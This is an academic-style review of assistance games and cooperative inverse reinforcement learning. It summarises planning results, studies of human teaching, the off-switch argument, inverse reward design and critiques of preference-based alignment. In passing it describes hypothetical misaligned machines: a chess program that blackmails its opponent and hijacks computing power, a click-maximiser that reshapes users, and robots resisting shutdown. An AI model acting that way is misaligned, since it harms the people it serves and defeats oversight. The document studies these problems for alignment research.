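Ignoring H's other actions can't lose the best solution, because H and R share a payoff. Once R's plan is fixed, the action that is best for H is also best for the pair, so a best pair of policies never needs her to choose a worse one. This argument would fail if their goals differed, since H's best reply could then hurt R. It also relies on H knowing everything R knows about the state of the world, as she does in a CIRL game.

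The number of options per step falls from $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}|A^R|$ to $|A^R|$, or from 2,187 to 3 in the case of six recipes. The saving grows when the algorithm looks further ahead. With two ingredients and three recipes, the coordinator has 81 options and sees one of three moves by H, which gives $81 \times 81^3$, or about 43 million, two-step plans before it discards any. R on its own has $3 \times 3^3 = 81$. Malik and colleagues measured how long exact planning took with the standard update and with theirs:

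| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both versions than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the standard version had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

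### Imperfect people and larger kitchens

Step 4 assumes that H always picks her best action, but Malik and colleagues also handled an H who doesn't, by replacing the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. This works for any rule that depends only on her Q-values, such as Boltzmann rationality. With β = 5, an H who wants a sandwich would make the right first move in the table about 98% of the time, so the plan would be worth about 0.98 to her instead of 1, before counting mistakes on the second turn. Fisac and colleagues' method allowed only the Boltzmann rule, and it could not guarantee the best solution because it approximated R's beliefs on a grid.

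The modified update also fits into approximate POMDP solvers, which can handle larger problems than exact planning can. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) computes the best plan only for a sample of beliefs. Its error shrinks as the sample covers more of the beliefs that R could reach, and Malik and colleagues proved an error bound for their version that shrinks in the same way. Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) builds a tree of possible futures by simulating play many times. Their version also keeps a running estimate of the value of each of H's actions under each θ, and these estimates approach the true values as simulations increase.

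In the cooking task with five ingredients, standard PBVI found no plan with any value in an hour. The modified version found the best possible plan with five, six and seven ingredients. With 30,000 simulations, the modified POMCP was the only one of three methods that could handle six or seven ingredients. On four ingredients and four recipes, it reached an average value of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for standard POMCP and 0.51 for a method designed for teams, though results varied widely between runs. Another test simulated a Mars rover that a scientist steers for part of the day and that collects rocks on its own for the rest. Standard POMCP and the team method ran out of memory on this test as soon as the rover could take more than one step on its own.

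The largest cooking problem had about 10 billion states, which is a lot for a planner of this type but a tiny number compared with a real kitchen. Malik and colleagues wrote that they were still far from handling the continuous, high-dimensional real world. AssistanceZero, which later applied assistance games to much larger worlds, finds only approximate solutions. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe exact planning as intractable for a robot that must compute its strategy while it works.

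### Doing nothing as a signal

Exact solutions let Malik and colleagues examine the best pairs of policies. In the sandwich-and-soup game, R starts by making meat, which both meals need. H makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich.

In the IRL version of the game, H acts as if she were cooking alone and picks at random among the ingredients her recipe calls for, which are meat or bread for a sandwich and any of the three for soup. If she makes bread, R calculates a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, that she wants a sandwich. R then makes more bread, which is too much if she wanted soup. In the group's tests, IRL pairs failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while the best CIRL pair always succeeded.

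The table of first moves gives a reason for H to do nothing instead of making bread, even though a sandwich needs bread. Under one plan, R interprets bread as a sign of soup, so making bread ruins the sandwich. Under another plan, which is just as good, R interprets bread as a sign of a sandwich, so making bread ruins the soup. Making tomatoes for soup and doing nothing for a sandwich works under both plans, and it avoids bread, the one move whose meaning depends on a convention.

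This is easy to arrange for two programs when a single algorithm computes their strategies together. A person would need to realise that a pause can carry information and that R will interpret it that way.

### How much depends on the person

In another test, Malik and colleagues trained R with one of four types of H, then paired it with the same type or a different one. H either taught R, as in the CIRL solution, or cooked as if R were not learning from her, and in each case she made either no mistakes or Boltzmann-type mistakes. The table gives the share of meals that were right, with three ingredients and four recipes.

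| How H really behaves | R trained with a teacher, no mistakes | R trained with a teacher, some mistakes | R trained with a non-teacher, no mistakes | R trained with a non-teacher, some mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

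H's behaviour matters far more than R's expectations. Averaged over the four robots, an H who teaches but makes some mistakes gets the right meal 91% of the time, compared with 70% for an H who makes no mistakes but doesn't teach. Averaged over the different kinds of H, three of the robots get about 76%, and the robot in the last column does clearly worse. Even a robot that doesn't expect teaching makes perfect meals when H teaches without mistakes. The group concluded that H's teaching makes the pair robust to her errors, and a larger test with ten kinds of H, some of them biased towards doing nothing, gave the same result.

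The table therefore moves much of the burden from the algorithm to the person. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether people would take it on. Twelve people between 18 and 25, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots. They had two turns and between two and five possible recipes. The experimenters told them that one robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it, and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

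Across all tasks, the student robot did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots performed about equally with two, three or four recipes, but the student was clearly better with five. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with. Many said they had behaved the same way with both. One explained that she always picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", so she was teaching whether or not the robot expected it.

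Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the same results as strong evidence that CIRL works better in practice. The cautious description fits better, because the measured advantage comes from a single condition in which each person cooked once with each robot. The labels "student" and "observer" may also have influenced the ratings. The participants' comments about teaching are the most useful result, but the participants were young people with technical training, and the task was short enough to think through.

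### When people don't teach as the model says

Milli and Dragan, who had both worked on the 2017 obedience paper, published *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* in 2019. They asked whether a robot does more harm by expecting teaching from a person who doesn't teach or by failing to expect it from one who does. They call a person who simply does the task "literal", and use the same word for a robot that expects such a person.

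Their example is a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. Everyone allows walking on the pavement. A literal person who doesn't mind walking on the grass takes each route half the time. A pedagogic person who doesn't mind always walks on the grass, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts by treating both possibilities as equally likely and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot concludes that there is a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed. A pragmatic robot concludes that there is no chance, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was pedagogic, the literal robot favours the right answer but is less certain than it should be. If she was literal and doesn't mind the grass, the pragmatic robot is certain of something false.

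Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game with a common payoff. Let $U(H,R)$ be what a pair earns. $H_0$ is the literal person and $R_0$ is the best response to her. $H_1$ is the pedagogic person, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$. Then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is the best robot for $H_0$, the second because $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ when the robot is $R_0$, and the third because $R_1$ is the best robot for $H_1$. A teacher paired with a literal robot therefore does at least as well as a non-teaching person paired with a pragmatic robot. The proof requires only that $H_1$ do at least as well as she would by ignoring the robot, so she need not be rational.

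But if the person does teach, the pragmatic robot is at least as good as the literal one, so the choice between them depends on how many people teach and how much each mistake loses. To find out, Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from sixty people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants moved through grids of tiles in three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see their route, and that they would also earn what the learner earned in a different grid. These teachers tended to visit more of the safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

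Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot and counted how often each one identified the right reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers. With teachers, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison favored the pragmatic robot, because its model of teaching came from cognitive science and its parameters were the ones that Ho and colleagues had found to match these demonstrations best.

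The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot when Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its shortfall with people came from differences between real teachers and the model. One difference was that people varied. The literal model described 90% of the non-teachers better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the teachers. When the simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model at that 70% rate, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead, so this variation explained only part of its shortfall. Milli and Dragan could not identify the differences that caused the rest.

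Fitting people more closely didn't help either. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' routes much better than either model alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan constructed a small example to show how this can happen. Suppose that three people want A and six want B, and that each takes one of three routes:

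| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People who want B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives route 2 a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so a robot using it can't tell which goal a person on route 2 has. A worse model, in which people who want B take route 2 twice as often as they really do, makes the observed routes a quarter as likely. But when the robot sees a person take route 2, the worse model leads it to guess B with a probability of 2/3, which is the correct share.

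The example depends on the robot's prior, which treats A and B as equally likely although B is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the accurate model also gives 2/3. But designers of real systems don't know the right prior, so a designer who chooses a model of people by how well it predicts their behavior may still end up with a robot that understands them less well. Milli and Dragan suggested focusing on robots that people find easy to teach, and thought that simpler robots might be better.

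The data come from one type of grid, and the teachers believed they were teaching another person. The pilot study by Malik and colleagues suggests the opposite, but its participants knew which robot expected teaching and had only two turns to plan.

Lazarski and Fisac replied to the doubts about pragmatic robots with an example in which a literal robot can't be corrected. A person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. After two blocks, the "wide" shape needs two more at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves next. She wants the wide shape, which the robot thinks has a probability of 0.25, so she puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would do this half the time, so it raises the probability of the wide shape only to 0.4. It puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape, and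 no other move by the person would have prevented this. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top, because a block at the side might mislead it, so it takes a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape.

In the same example, the literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong 25% of the time. The pragmatic robot is never wrong if people teach. If they don't, the 75% who want the tall shape start at the side half the time, and the robot builds the wide one for them, so it is wrong 37.5% of the time. The pragmatic robot is wrong less often than the literal one only if more than a third of the people who want the tall shape teach.

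Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible solution in every game where H can signal each goal without losing any reward. In these games, computing the strategy takes no longer than it would if R knew the goal. They also argue that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, even when the model of people is inaccurate, and so leave people with more control. Their results come from theory and calculations with the block example. They tested no people, so their results don't overturn the finding that the pragmatic robot was no better with real teachers.

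### Preferences and irrationality

Every method so far assumes something about how H's actions follow from her wishes. It would be safer if R could learn this as well, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that R can't discover both what people want and how they go wrong just by watching them, however long it watches.

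They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. They then make the robot's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. It only has to split this behaviour into a reward and a planner. Consider someone who makes coffee every morning. All of these descriptions fit:

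- She wants coffee and is good at getting what she wants.
- She hates coffee and reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wants nothing at all and makes coffee anyway.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and nothing beyond that.

For any reward function there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some possible reward function. More observation doesn't help, because these pairs of planner and reward function all imply the same behaviour in every situation. It does help with the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, as in the case of the vacuum robot that has never been near the piano.

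When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner. The strange descriptions are very simple by this measure. Describing the person who wants nothing takes little more than a program for her behaviour. Turning "wants coffee and is competent" into "hates coffee and is perverse" takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. A preference for simple theories therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

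The description that people would recognise as right is probably much longer. It has to specify how large each human bias is and when it applies. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their case a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. They prove the part about minus signs, but the proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could make any description short.

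The result shows that the Boltzmann formula, or whatever rule replaces it in Malik and colleagues' method, supplies an assumption about people that no amount of data on behaviour could supply. It doesn't show that CIRL or IRL fails in practice, since nobody builds robots without assumptions about people. A designer who uses such a rule has made a judgement about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements "normative assumptions", and they point out that people make them about each other all the time and often agree. They hoped that researchers could find a small set of these assumptions and learn the rest from data. That may also be difficult, since Milli and Dragan found that a better fit to behaviour did not lead to better inferences about rewards.

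### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea behind CIRL to the person who writes a robot's reward function. The robot treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, whereas an ordinary robot treats it as the definition of its task. It also takes into account the situations the designer had in mind when writing the function.

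In their example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, to prefer dirt paths and to keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt. In use, the robot meets lava, which she never considered. The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well on the test maps:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

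Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights that Alice wrote, $w^*$ is what she truly wants, and $\tilde{\phi}$ lists the feature totals that a robot using $\tilde{w}$ produces on the test maps. Since those maps contain no lava, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass from Alice's reward but nothing about lava, and remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

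The robot's next move depends on how it handles uncertainty. If it thinks the weight on lava is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the average is 0. A robot that acts on the average, which is the policy Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper gives for when learning is over, would walk straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot judge each square by the worst weights among a sample from its belief, which makes it treat the weight on lava as −1. A worst case is only bad compared with something, so this method needs a reference point. Of the three they tried, the average features on the test maps worked best.

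In simulated grids in which 5% of the squares were lava, this robot went into the lava much less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. It also avoided the lava when two sensors that had always agreed on the test maps disagreed, and one of them read lava as the target. In a harder version, Alice had no label for lava and specified her reward on raw sensor readings with 50 dimensions. The method still helped, but all the robots did much worse when she first sorted the readings into grass, dirt and target. The robot that took her reward literally did worse because some of the lava was then classified as target. The new method did worse because it considered only linear rewards, but had to work from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, which is a non-linear transformation of the readings.

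*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on this method. Designers write a separate reward function for each test environment instead of one that has to work in all of them. The robot treats each function as an observation of the same true reward. This made the designers' work easier and led to better behaviour overall.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expected the robot would eventually need to use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer. They also had no data on real designers. Alice, the designer in their model, makes random errors, while real people may repeatedly leave out the same things. The method also can't recover the true reward if the robot's prior excludes it.

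## Human Compatible and the 2020 edition of the textbook

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers that Viking published in October 2019, proposes a rule against priors that exclude what people really want. Russell wrote that the machine must give some probability, perhaps a very small one, to every preference that a person could logically have. Evidence can then always correct the machine, although this may take a while. If the truth starts with a probability of one in a million, and each observation favours it two to one over the alternatives, the machine needs about 20 observations to raise that probability to one half. The rule sets a requirement for the prior but includes no method for finding one that meets it.

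### From CIRL to assistance games

In February 2019, Russell (2019) was still using a slide headed "Basic CIRL game". It shows a person who acts roughly according to her preferences θ, and a robot that tries to satisfy those preferences without knowing them, starting from a prior. *Human Compatible*, published eight months later, used the name "assistance game", and the textbook adopted it the next spring. In Russell's *The Future of AI*, the final lecture of Berkeley's introductory AI course in spring 2021, the slide shows the same game under the heading "Basic assistance game".

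Others also adopted the term "assistance games". Filan used it to introduce the research in a June 2021 interview with Hadfield-Menell, although the first paper he listed was "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning".

The new name, "assistance game", fits the model better because inverse reinforcement learning is only one thing the robot might do in the game. It can also ask questions, wait, or let the person switch it off. Fern and colleagues had also used the word "assistance" for their earlier hidden-goal model, which the game extends.

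### The three principles

Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve *its* objectives. He wants machines that are beneficial, meaning that people can expect the machines' actions to achieve *people's* objectives. He uses the term "standard model" for building machines that optimise a fixed objective supplied to them, and points out that control theory, statistics, operations research and economics work the same way.

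Russell's objection is that nobody can write down the right objective for a real-world task, and a better optimiser does more damage with a wrong one. His usual example is social media. A program that maximises clicks can get more of them by learning what people want or by changing people until they are easier to predict. The objective rewards both, although the company never asked for the second.

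In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell meant the three principles as guidance for people who design machines, not as rules to be coded into the machines. Each principle corresponds to a part of the CIRL game: the shared payoff, the hidden θ, and the robot's use of the person's actions as evidence. In a September 2020 talk, Russell went straight from the principles to the game, saying that the robot solves "a formally defined assistance game" and that the best solutions include asking permission and accepting shutdown.

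The principles cover much more than the game does. The game has one person with fixed preferences, while Russell's "preferences" belong to everyone and include everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. His "behaviour" includes any choice between options. The 2019 and 2021 slides both include the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" beside the off-switch diagram. The proof holds only under the off-switch game's assumptions about the person and the robot's beliefs.

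Russell was open about how much remains to be done. In *Human Compatible*, the chapter that presents the solution is 27 pages long, and the next chapter, "Complications: Us", is 35 pages.

### What the reviewers disputed

Ian Sample of the *Guardian* called *Human Compatible* the most important AI book of the year. Critical reviewers mostly disputed the danger and paid less attention to the remedy. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, doubted in *Nature* that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, and he saw no intelligence in Russell's imagined robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and social judgement, which would restrain such a machine.

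Russell and Norvig's textbook contains an answer to this, though they don't present it as one. They imagine a chess machine that can reason about the world beyond the board. It might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time, or hijack extra computing power. Russell and Norvig write that none of this would be insane or unintelligent, because it follows logically from making victory the machine's only objective. In his 2021 lecture, Russell set the words "Antarctic krill", "bacteria" and "aliens" beside the claim that smarter machines will automatically act in the best interests of humans. He seems to be asking why, if intelligence did bring benevolence, it would be towards humans in particular.

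Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence". Only the behaviour of actual machines can settle whether Mitchell is right that they will pick up human judgement as they become more capable. If they do, a wrong objective is less dangerous than Russell thinks, and a robot needs less uncertainty to be safe.

### A changed definition of AI

Pearson published the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* on 28 April 2020. It has 1,136 pages, according to the bookseller InformIT (2021). About a quarter of the material is new, and the authors largely rewrote the rest.

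One of the listed changes is to the definition of AI. Russell and Norvig explain in their preface that earlier editions defined the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximise expected utility, with the objective supplied by the human designers. They no longer assume that the system knows the objective. It may be uncertain about what the people it works for want, and it must learn what to maximise while still working properly in the meantime. Pearson's page for Russell and Norvig (2020) also lists the new definition among the main updates.

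Russell and Norvig (1995) had already warned about the dirt-dumping vacuum robot 25 years earlier, in a footnote to the first edition. Their remedy then was to choose a better measure, the cleanliness of the floor, although they admitted that this is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. In the 2020 edition, they instead tell designers to expect their measure to be wrong in some way, and to build a machine that allows for this.

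In the third edition (2010), Russell and Norvig mentioned the possibility that AI could threaten human survival, but largely by surveying what various writers had said about it. In the fourth (2020), they make the argument themselves, in the first chapter. The opening paragraph of the third edition's preface described the breadth of the field as logic, probability, continuous mathematics, perception, reasoning, learning and action. The fourth edition's adds fairness, trust, social good and safety.

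### Where the idea appears

The idea comes up in seven sections of the book. The page counts below are for whole sections. They are worked out from the US edition's table of contents, except for the last two rows, which use the Global Edition's. The Global Edition is an international version with some different chapter numbers.

| Section (US numbering) | What it contributes | Length of whole section |
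|---|---|---|
| 1.1 What is AI? | the standard model and value alignment | 4 pages |
| 1.5 Risks and benefits of AI | the argument for uncertain machines | 3 pages |
| 16.7 Unknown preferences | the off-switch result | 4 pages |
| 18.2 Non-cooperative game theory | assistance games | 21 pages |
| 22.6 Apprenticeship and inverse reinforcement learning | learning preferences from behaviour | 3 pages |
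| 26.8 Humans and robots | robots that interact with people | 7 pages |
| 27.3 The ethics of AI | why human preferences are hard to learn or follow | 19 pages |

These sections total 61 pages, or about 5% of the book, but that includes material on other subjects. Assistance games are one of many topics in the game theory section, and the ethics section covers safety alongside subjects such as privacy, fairness and the future of work. Sections 16.7, 22.6 and 26.8, which deal entirely with people's preferences or with robots among people, total 14 pages. A fair estimate for the whole idea is 20 to 30 pages, or about 2%.

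The opening chapter explains in words why it is hard to give a machine the right objective. A chess program comes with its objective built in, but a self-driving car doesn't. If the car's goal is strictly to be safe, it will stay in the garage. Once it leaves, somebody has to decide how much risk of injury the journey is worth, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passenger's comfort. Russell and Norvig say that such questions are hard to answer in advance. Designers can reset a system that has the wrong objective and try again in a laboratory, but not once the system is in use in the world.

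Section 1.5 discusses the long-term risk. It quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would eventually take control and describes the "gorilla problem", which is that humans and gorillas descend from the same species, yet gorillas now have essentially no control over their own future. The section then discusses Wiener's warning and the Midas story and, like the 2016 paper, proposes putting no definite purpose into the machine.

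The section on unknown preferences begins with an agent that is unsure of its own tastes, such as a customer who has never tried a flavour of ice cream. This case needs no new theory, because the uncertainty can be moved out of the utility function and into an ordinary random variable ("likes this flavour"). The section then considers a machine that is unsure of somebody else's tastes. A robot called Robbie is thinking of booking an expensive hotel room for Harriet, who is busy, and can either book it or check with her first. The mathematics is the same as in the off-switch game with a rational human.

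Russell and Norvig summarise this result too strongly in the opening chapter, where they write that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". Uncertainty isn't enough. If Robbie thinks the hotel room is worth either 10 or 20 to Harriet, he gains nothing by asking, since she would say yes in both cases. Uncertainty isn't strictly necessary either, because a designer could reward a machine for being switched off. Russell and Norvig are more careful in chapter 16, where they say that waiting and acting are equally good only when Robbie is already certain that Harriet likes the plan.

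The textbook's chapter on multiagent decision making presents assistance games formally. Students meet them after Nash equilibria, so they can see the human and the robot as two players. The worked example is the paperclips-and-staples game from the 2016 paper. Russell and Norvig credit Michael Wooldridge, a specialist in multi-agent systems who had no part in that paper, as the chapter's contributing writer.

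The reinforcement learning chapter has three pages on learning from a demonstrator, including IRL, which Russell and Norvig describe as a way for machines to learn more about human preferences from the choices people make. These pages come after five sections on how to learn when the reward is given, so they read as a special topic.

Anca Dragan, one of the 2016 paper's four authors, wrote the robotics chapter. Its section on people and robots is new in this edition. Russell and Norvig omit the chapter from their list of places where the new framework appears, even though they name human–robot interaction as the area where fixed objectives cause particular trouble.

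In the chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety, Russell and Norvig raise doubts about their own proposal. People's preferences affect their choices through very complex mental processes, so it is hard to infer the preferences from the choices. People also may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group, in which case it isn't clear what an AI system should do for them.

### The other 98%

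Russell and Norvig write that because nearly all research had followed the standard model, "almost all of the technical material in this edition reflects that intellectual framework". They call this "perhaps unfortunate" and describe their material on the new framework as "some early results".

In his 2021 lecture, Russell listed what would have to change across the field under the heading "Rebuild AI on a New Foundation". Search and planning assume a known goal and known costs. Constraint satisfaction assumes known constraints, and Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning assume a known reward. Supervised learning assumes a known loss function, which sets how bad each kind of mistake is. Robotics assumes all of these. The list matches the main technical chapters of the textbook almost one for one.

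Route planning shows what a rebuilt chapter might involve. Suppose a toll road takes 20 minutes and a free road takes 30. The planner doesn't know how much the passenger minds the toll, but thinks avoiding it could be worth anything from 0 to 15 minutes to her, with all values equally likely. On average the toll is equivalent to 7.5 extra minutes, so the planner should take the toll road, for a total of 27.5. A standard shortest-path algorithm can find this route once the unknown value is replaced with its average. But there is a one-in-three chance that the toll bothers her by more than 10 minutes, and in those cases the free road would have been better by 2.5 minutes on average. Asking her is therefore worth up to 50 seconds of her time. A planner that takes this into account has to compare questions as well as roads, which the textbook's search algorithms aren't designed to do.

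Russell ended the lecture's main argument by saying, "It isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". His textbook, published a year earlier, could apply this view in its definition of the field but hardly at all in its algorithms.

### Who teaches it

The textbook is widely used. In the preface to the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig mention a list of over 1,400 schools on the book's website, and the author's note to the Penguin edition of Russell's *Human Compatible* gives a figure of over 1,300 universities. By 2023 the figure had passed 1,500. According to Five Books, a book recommendation site, it is among the top-ranked AI textbooks of the Open Syllabus Project, which collects university reading lists. But the website lists schools that "have used" the book, so the list doesn't show which edition or chapters a course uses now.

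Russell and Norvig allow about a week of lectures for each of the 28 chapters, so a one-semester course has to leave many of them out. Some courses skip the few pages on assistance games. The learning objectives of *Lecture 18*, a one-hour class on the multiagent chapter, are the forms of games, Nash equilibria, cooperative game theory, and auctions, voting and bargaining, but not assistance games. In October 2024, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, taught multi-agent systems from sections 17.5 and 17.6 (UMBC, 2024). No version of the fourth edition has a section 17.6, so the course was apparently still following the 2010 edition, which doesn't cover assistance games.

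Other courses teach the idea, though they seem to have taken it from Russell's talks rather than from the technical chapters. UC Davis slides made after the release of ChatGPT present the three principles and the off-switch problem in nearly the same words as Russell's slides. A University of Hamburg lecture from the winter of 2025–26 explicitly cites his presentations on provably beneficial AI as the source of its arguments. At Berkeley, Russell taught the game himself in the last lecture of the course.

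In these few courses, students hear the argument for building machines that are uncertain about human preferences, but they get little or no practice in solving an assistance game. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

The textbook predates the era of chatbots. Pearson issued a Global Edition, Russell and Norvig (2024), in July 2024, but it is the fourth edition, which Pearson was still selling in June 2026.

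### Whose verdict is it?

A topic normally enters a textbook after many research groups have worked on it. Assistance games entered Russell and Norvig's while most of the papers about them still came from Berkeley. The book's catalogue entry lists Dragan as a contributor, so two of the 2016 paper's four authors, Russell and Dragan, worked on the book.

According to the preface, over 600 people read parts of the 2020 edition and suggested improvements. The contributors included Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the chapter on deep learning and had voiced doubts about value alignment in 2016. All the contributors evidently found the new definition of AI acceptable enough to take part, but they didn't necessarily agree with it, since each was responsible only for their own chapter.

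Norvig's agreement counts for more, because he co-wrote the textbook but had no part in the CIRL papers. He shares Russell's worry about objectives. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, he said that the difficult part of AI is deciding what to optimise, not the algorithms. But a thoughtful defender of the standard model would say the same. Norvig's remark leaves the decision with people, who need to think harder about it, while Russell wants machines that work well even though people haven't managed to decide.

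The fourth edition shows that Russell, one of the field's best-known researchers, believes in the framework strongly enough to redefine the subject around it, and that Norvig accepted this. It is very weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. Better evidence of wider acceptance would be a textbook by authors with no connection to Berkeley that treats assistance games as a standard topic, or a syllabus that sets problems on them.

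### Are preferences the right target?

James McConnachie wrote in *The Times* that the technical parts of *Human Compatible* were too difficult and "its philosophical ones too easy". Most of that philosophy is in the book's first principle, that a machine should serve only human preferences.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue against this way of thinking, which they call "preferentist". They object to the assumptions that preferences adequately represent what people value and that being rational means maximising the satisfaction of one's preferences. They also object to the conclusion that AI systems should therefore aim to satisfy people's preferences.

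One of their arguments is that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose a woman can't choose between a job near her ageing parents and a better-paid job abroad. If she valued the two exactly equally, another €500 a year would make her choose the job abroad. Many people would still hesitate. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and when two numbers are equal, adding anything to one makes it larger. A robot in an assistance game that watches her hesitate will conclude that she values the jobs equally. When the employer abroad adds €500, it will accept on her behalf.

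She isn't necessarily irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on philosophical work showing that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory, and they add that the theory doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. It applies equally to someone who wants other people to suffer.

Russell's definition already answers part of the criticism. If preferences cover everything a person might care about, they include loyalty, fairness and the welfare of strangers, so the objection that values are richer than consumer tastes is much weaker. The definition doesn't help with the two jobs, because a ranking of whole futures still has to put one above the other or rank them equal. Russell concedes this difficulty and calls it a matter for research. The open problems listed in his 2021 lecture include three cases that the 2016 game excludes: people who are uncertain about their own preferences,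 people whose preferences change, and people whose preferences depend on their memories of what has already happened.

Changing preferences may be the most awkward of these problems for the first principle. The click-maximising program does harm by making people easier to predict. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of preferences could likewise succeed by giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy, unless the principle counts only the preferences they had beforehand. But people often have good reasons to change their minds, and a machine that served only their old preferences would hold them back.

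The lecture's other list of open problems is about serving many people. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone agrees on how likely each future is, any policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximises a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, with fixed weights. Critch, Russell and Desai showed in 2018 that this changes when people disagree about the facts. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot for one day, and its help that day is worth 1 to either of them. Ann is 90% sure that it will rain and Ben is 90% sure that it won't. Each expects 0.5 from tossing a coin for the robot, but 0.9 from agreeing that Ann gets it if it rains and Ben gets it if it doesn't, so both prefer to bet on the weather.

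In general, the weight the robot gives each person grows in proportion to how well that person's predictions turn out. Everyone agrees to this at the start, but a robot that followed the rule for years could end up working almost entirely for the best forecasters. The same lecture mentions sadism and envy, which a plain sum of preferences would count like any other preferences.

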